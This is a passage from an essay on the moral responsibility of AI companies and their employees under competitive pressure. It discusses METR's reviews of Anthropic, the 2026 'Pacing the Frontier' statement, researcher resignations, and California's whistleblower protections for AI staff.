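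The review also shows that an outside check depends on what the reviewer can see. METR saw an internal version of the report, with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR had only the internal report to work from, and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR said that none of its conclusions changed, but an outside check is not very secure if the company can suppress the result.

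Access then improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Five days later, in November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it used extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could still redact private information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Disagreements about thresholds matter because the promises to delay in Appendix A apply only to models that have crossed one.

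Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence for this work. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's criticisms in October suggest that it is willing to be candid, but this does not give it the power to stop a training run.

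More access to Anthropic would not be enough to test the lesser-evils argument. METR could learn how well Anthropic guards its models and whether its executives discussed shorter pauses, but not whether OpenAI or a Chinese developer would carry on without strong safeguards. For that, evaluators would need similar access to several competitors. Anthropic and other companies have pledged, under an agreement with the White House, to work with outside evaluators, so evaluators may eventually be able to compare what each company says about its rivals with what those rivals are doing.

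## Employees of AI companies: helping, staying and resisting

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development might soon become too fast to control, explained that competition made it hard for any company to slow down, and asked the US government for help. Most of them continued building AI afterwards. One signatory, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

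### "Pacing the Frontier"

The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand the results. Society might need more time, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

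akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

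Critics responded immediately. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply is that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, a view that *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) attributes to experts. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote instead, in a comment on the statement, that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally". A company that is unwilling to stop may still be able to, and OpenAI had paused some of its own training that same month. Sinofsky's objection is therefore a good one against the executives who signed, but it is unfair to most of the other signatories, because an engineer at Google, for example, cannot make the company stop.

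The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories could reply that this was why they had asked for an international effort. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted any slowdown to be enforceable and to give no advantage to countries that stayed out. Michael Thiessen, an engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown a desire to cooperate. These replies address the danger of slowing down alone, but they don't show that China would sign an agreement or keep to it.

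Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought the statement was too mild. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse, and that its engineers would look foolish if they began by praising its potential to improve commutes.

### Which defence does the statement support?

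The statement suggests an excuse because it describes a pressure, but people offering an excuse have to admit a wrong, and the signatories did not jointly admit one. Individually, they differed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, which is close to denying wrongdoing. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely, which is the kind of admission an excuse requires.

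Some supporters also make Anthropic's lesser-evils argument for staying in the race, but the statement adds no new evidence for it.

Axios called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". If so, their excuse is weaker. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A company in that situation would go on racing even if its rivals had verifiably stopped, so it could hardly blame them for its decision. The excuse works better for a company that would stop if it were sure the others would too. Anthropic said in June that it would support a pause on roughly those terms. Nobody can test this until there is a reliable way to check who has stopped, which is a good reason to build the tools the signatories want.

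Asking for regulation strengthens an excuse, because it suggests that the signatories do not welcome the pressure. The Krupp officials, by contrast, were eager to use forced labour. Asking for regulation also partly meets Heath's condition about lobbying. But signing was easy and committed no company to anything. Critics suspect that big AI companies ask for regulation to keep out smaller competitors, although The Next Web points out that nobody has proved this motive. Even if the critics are right, the request could still be good, but it would be weaker evidence that the companies are racing reluctantly.

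Asking for help also doesn't excuse what a company does while it waits for an answer. Chiquita kept paying the AUC after it had told the Justice Department about the payments, when it could have been looking for a buyer. AI companies can also act while they wait. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

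Antitrust law is one obstacle to joint restraint. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that companies would currently risk liability if they agreed with each other to restrain themselves. This risk is a reason to ask the government for legal protection, but it does not prevent a company from pausing alone or publishing the conditions under which it would stop.

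Some of the signatories run the companies, and this matters a great deal. Junior researchers face competition that other people create, while Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta create it for one another. Each may be unable to end it alone, but as a group they cannot blame it all on outsiders. They also have much more power over what their companies do than junior researchers do. Like John Park, executives who sign a request for help should be able to say what they have done with the authority they already have.

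### One shortened test, three people

Suppose an AI company normally spends eight weeks testing a new model for dangerous abilities. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so the chief executive cuts the testing to three weeks. An engineer finishes training the model. A safety researcher runs the shortened tests and writes the safety report that the company publishes at launch. Releasing the model is probably not a crime, so the rule on accessories is only a guide to moral responsibility here.

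If the chief executive's decision was justified, the other two may help with it, just as a neighbour could hold the ladder for the mother who broke into the hardware store. If it was only excused, each of them needs a defence of their own, like the friend who drove the second mother to her robbery.

The chief executive made the decision, so he is not an accessory and can't shift responsibility to anyone else. Even if Silver and Garofalo's excuse covered the company, it would not usually cover him. He could say that he reasonably overestimated the danger from the competitor's model. But he is better placed than his staff to assess that danger, so we can expect more of him.

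The engineer makes the model more capable, and so more dangerous if the tests miss something. He may fear losing his job, but that is not duress. If he argues that somebody else would have trained the model, that shows at most that he adds little harm, not that he prevents any. The argument in section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework has the same limitation.

The engineer's best excuse is that he believed what the executives told him about the competitor. An engineer who cannot inspect a rival's model may reasonably rely on people whose job is to know about it. But Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. An engineer who notices this in his own company has less reason to trust its claims.

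The safety researcher's tests make the launch less dangerous, so she hardly needs a defence for running them. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an accomplice must normally have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, and her purpose is to prevent harm. Her report, however, may reassure customers and regulators who would otherwise object to the launch. They can still object if she states plainly that the company dropped five weeks of testing, but if she leaves this out, she is helping to mislead them, and the pressure on the chief executive does not excuse her.

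She may also be able to stop the launch. If the launch is merely excused, she may resist it by refusing her approval or appealing to the board. On Fletcher's theory she should not obstruct a justified launch, but her job might require her to do so, like the guard who has to stop every escaping prisoner. A company that gives someone the power to block unsafe launches presumably wants her to use it when the tests are incomplete, even if the chief executive has a good argument for going ahead.

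### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Coxon's work was closer to the engineer's than to the safety researcher's. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its raw ability. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that when he resigned on 8 September 2026, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

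Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He objected to the race itself rather than to a particular wrong that Anthropic might justify or excuse. Fortune (2026) quotes him urging other researchers not to put their heads down just because "it's happening anyway".

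Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Trying your best is a good excuse if you have to act. A surgeon at a roadside accident may operate with whatever is in her bag, but she should not do so in a clinic if the patient can wait for proper equipment. Anthropic thinks its situation is like the roadside accident, because others will build these systems if it does not.

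David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as its models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems that stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

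If Robinson is right, OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance after an accident. A company may have an excuse for a failure it could not have foreseen, but it loses that excuse through prior fault if it knowingly chose a method that was bound to produce failures. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that Robinson blamed a fast-paced culture focused on rapid development. Competition might explain the hurry, but the failures would still be predictable.

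Robinson's essay also provides some of what a helper may still owe. People who relied on those 12 reports have an interest in knowing that the person who led the writing doubts that the company is careful enough.

### Leave or stay?

On 8 October Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging researchers who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He accepted that there are "real reasons to continue", since insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the claims that America must beat China and that one company must beat another, saying that none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to develop.

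Bengio also wrote that he had played down the risks for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. His account is a useful warning to anyone whose reasons for staying are convenient for them. Bengio has his own interest, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing safer AI and wants to recruit researchers.

The argument for staying is a lesser-evils defence applied to an individual. Benton describes safety researchers who feel that they must either leave and let less conscientious people replace them, or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm. Staying would be justified only if a researcher stayed in order to reduce the harm, and reduced it by more than her work added. A manager tried at Nuremberg who claimed to have kept his post to protect forced workers would have had to show much the same.

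A safety researcher's contribution depends on who would replace her. Suppose she would catch nine dangerous flaws in a year and her replacement would catch seven. By staying, she stops two flaws from getting through. Similarly, an engineer who trains models can reason that if he left, his replacement would train almost the same model, so leaving would prevent very little. Both calculations are reasonable, but employees need to be consistent. The researcher cannot take credit for catching all nine flaws while disowning her part in the company's progress on the grounds that somebody else would have done that work.

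The calculation also changes if many people leave at once, because Anthropic could replace one engineer fairly easily but would struggle to replace all 533 employees who had signed by the first day. But if they all left, Anthropic would also lose many of the people most likely to object to a dangerous launch. Bengio's call is therefore more convincing for engineers who work on capabilities than for safety staff, though safety staff may be the most likely to answer it.

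Someone who can delay a launch has the strongest case for staying. A company without such people might have released GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September. A researcher whose warnings never change anything has a much weaker case. She would do well to decide in advance what would make her leave, since it is easy to find reasons to stay a little longer.

Employees who leave can still have influence. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. The move gives METR someone who knows how Anthropic works, but it also adds to METR's close ties with AI companies.

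### Legal protection for employees who report risks

Employees who stay can also report what they see, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

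The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Like Greenawalt's account of justification, this standard protects someone who acts on good evidence and turns out to be wrong. Requiring certainty would make little sense when a researcher can see only part of what her company is doing.

However, the Act covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety researcher would qualify, but the engineer probably would not. California's general whistleblower law gives him some protection if he reports suspected lawbreaking, and federal securities law gives him some if he tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company has misled investors. Neither law helps him much if he thinks a training run is reckless but legal.

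The Act also does not protect an employee who goes to the press. Coxon and Robinson published their criticisms when they resigned or afterwards, but the Act would not have protected them had they published while still employed. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether the law protected them would depend on what they disclosed and to whom.

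Contracts can discourage people from speaking even after they leave. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up OpenAI equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to disparage the company. California's Act now bars a developer from using a contract to prevent a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general, but that protection does not cover an essay in a magazine.
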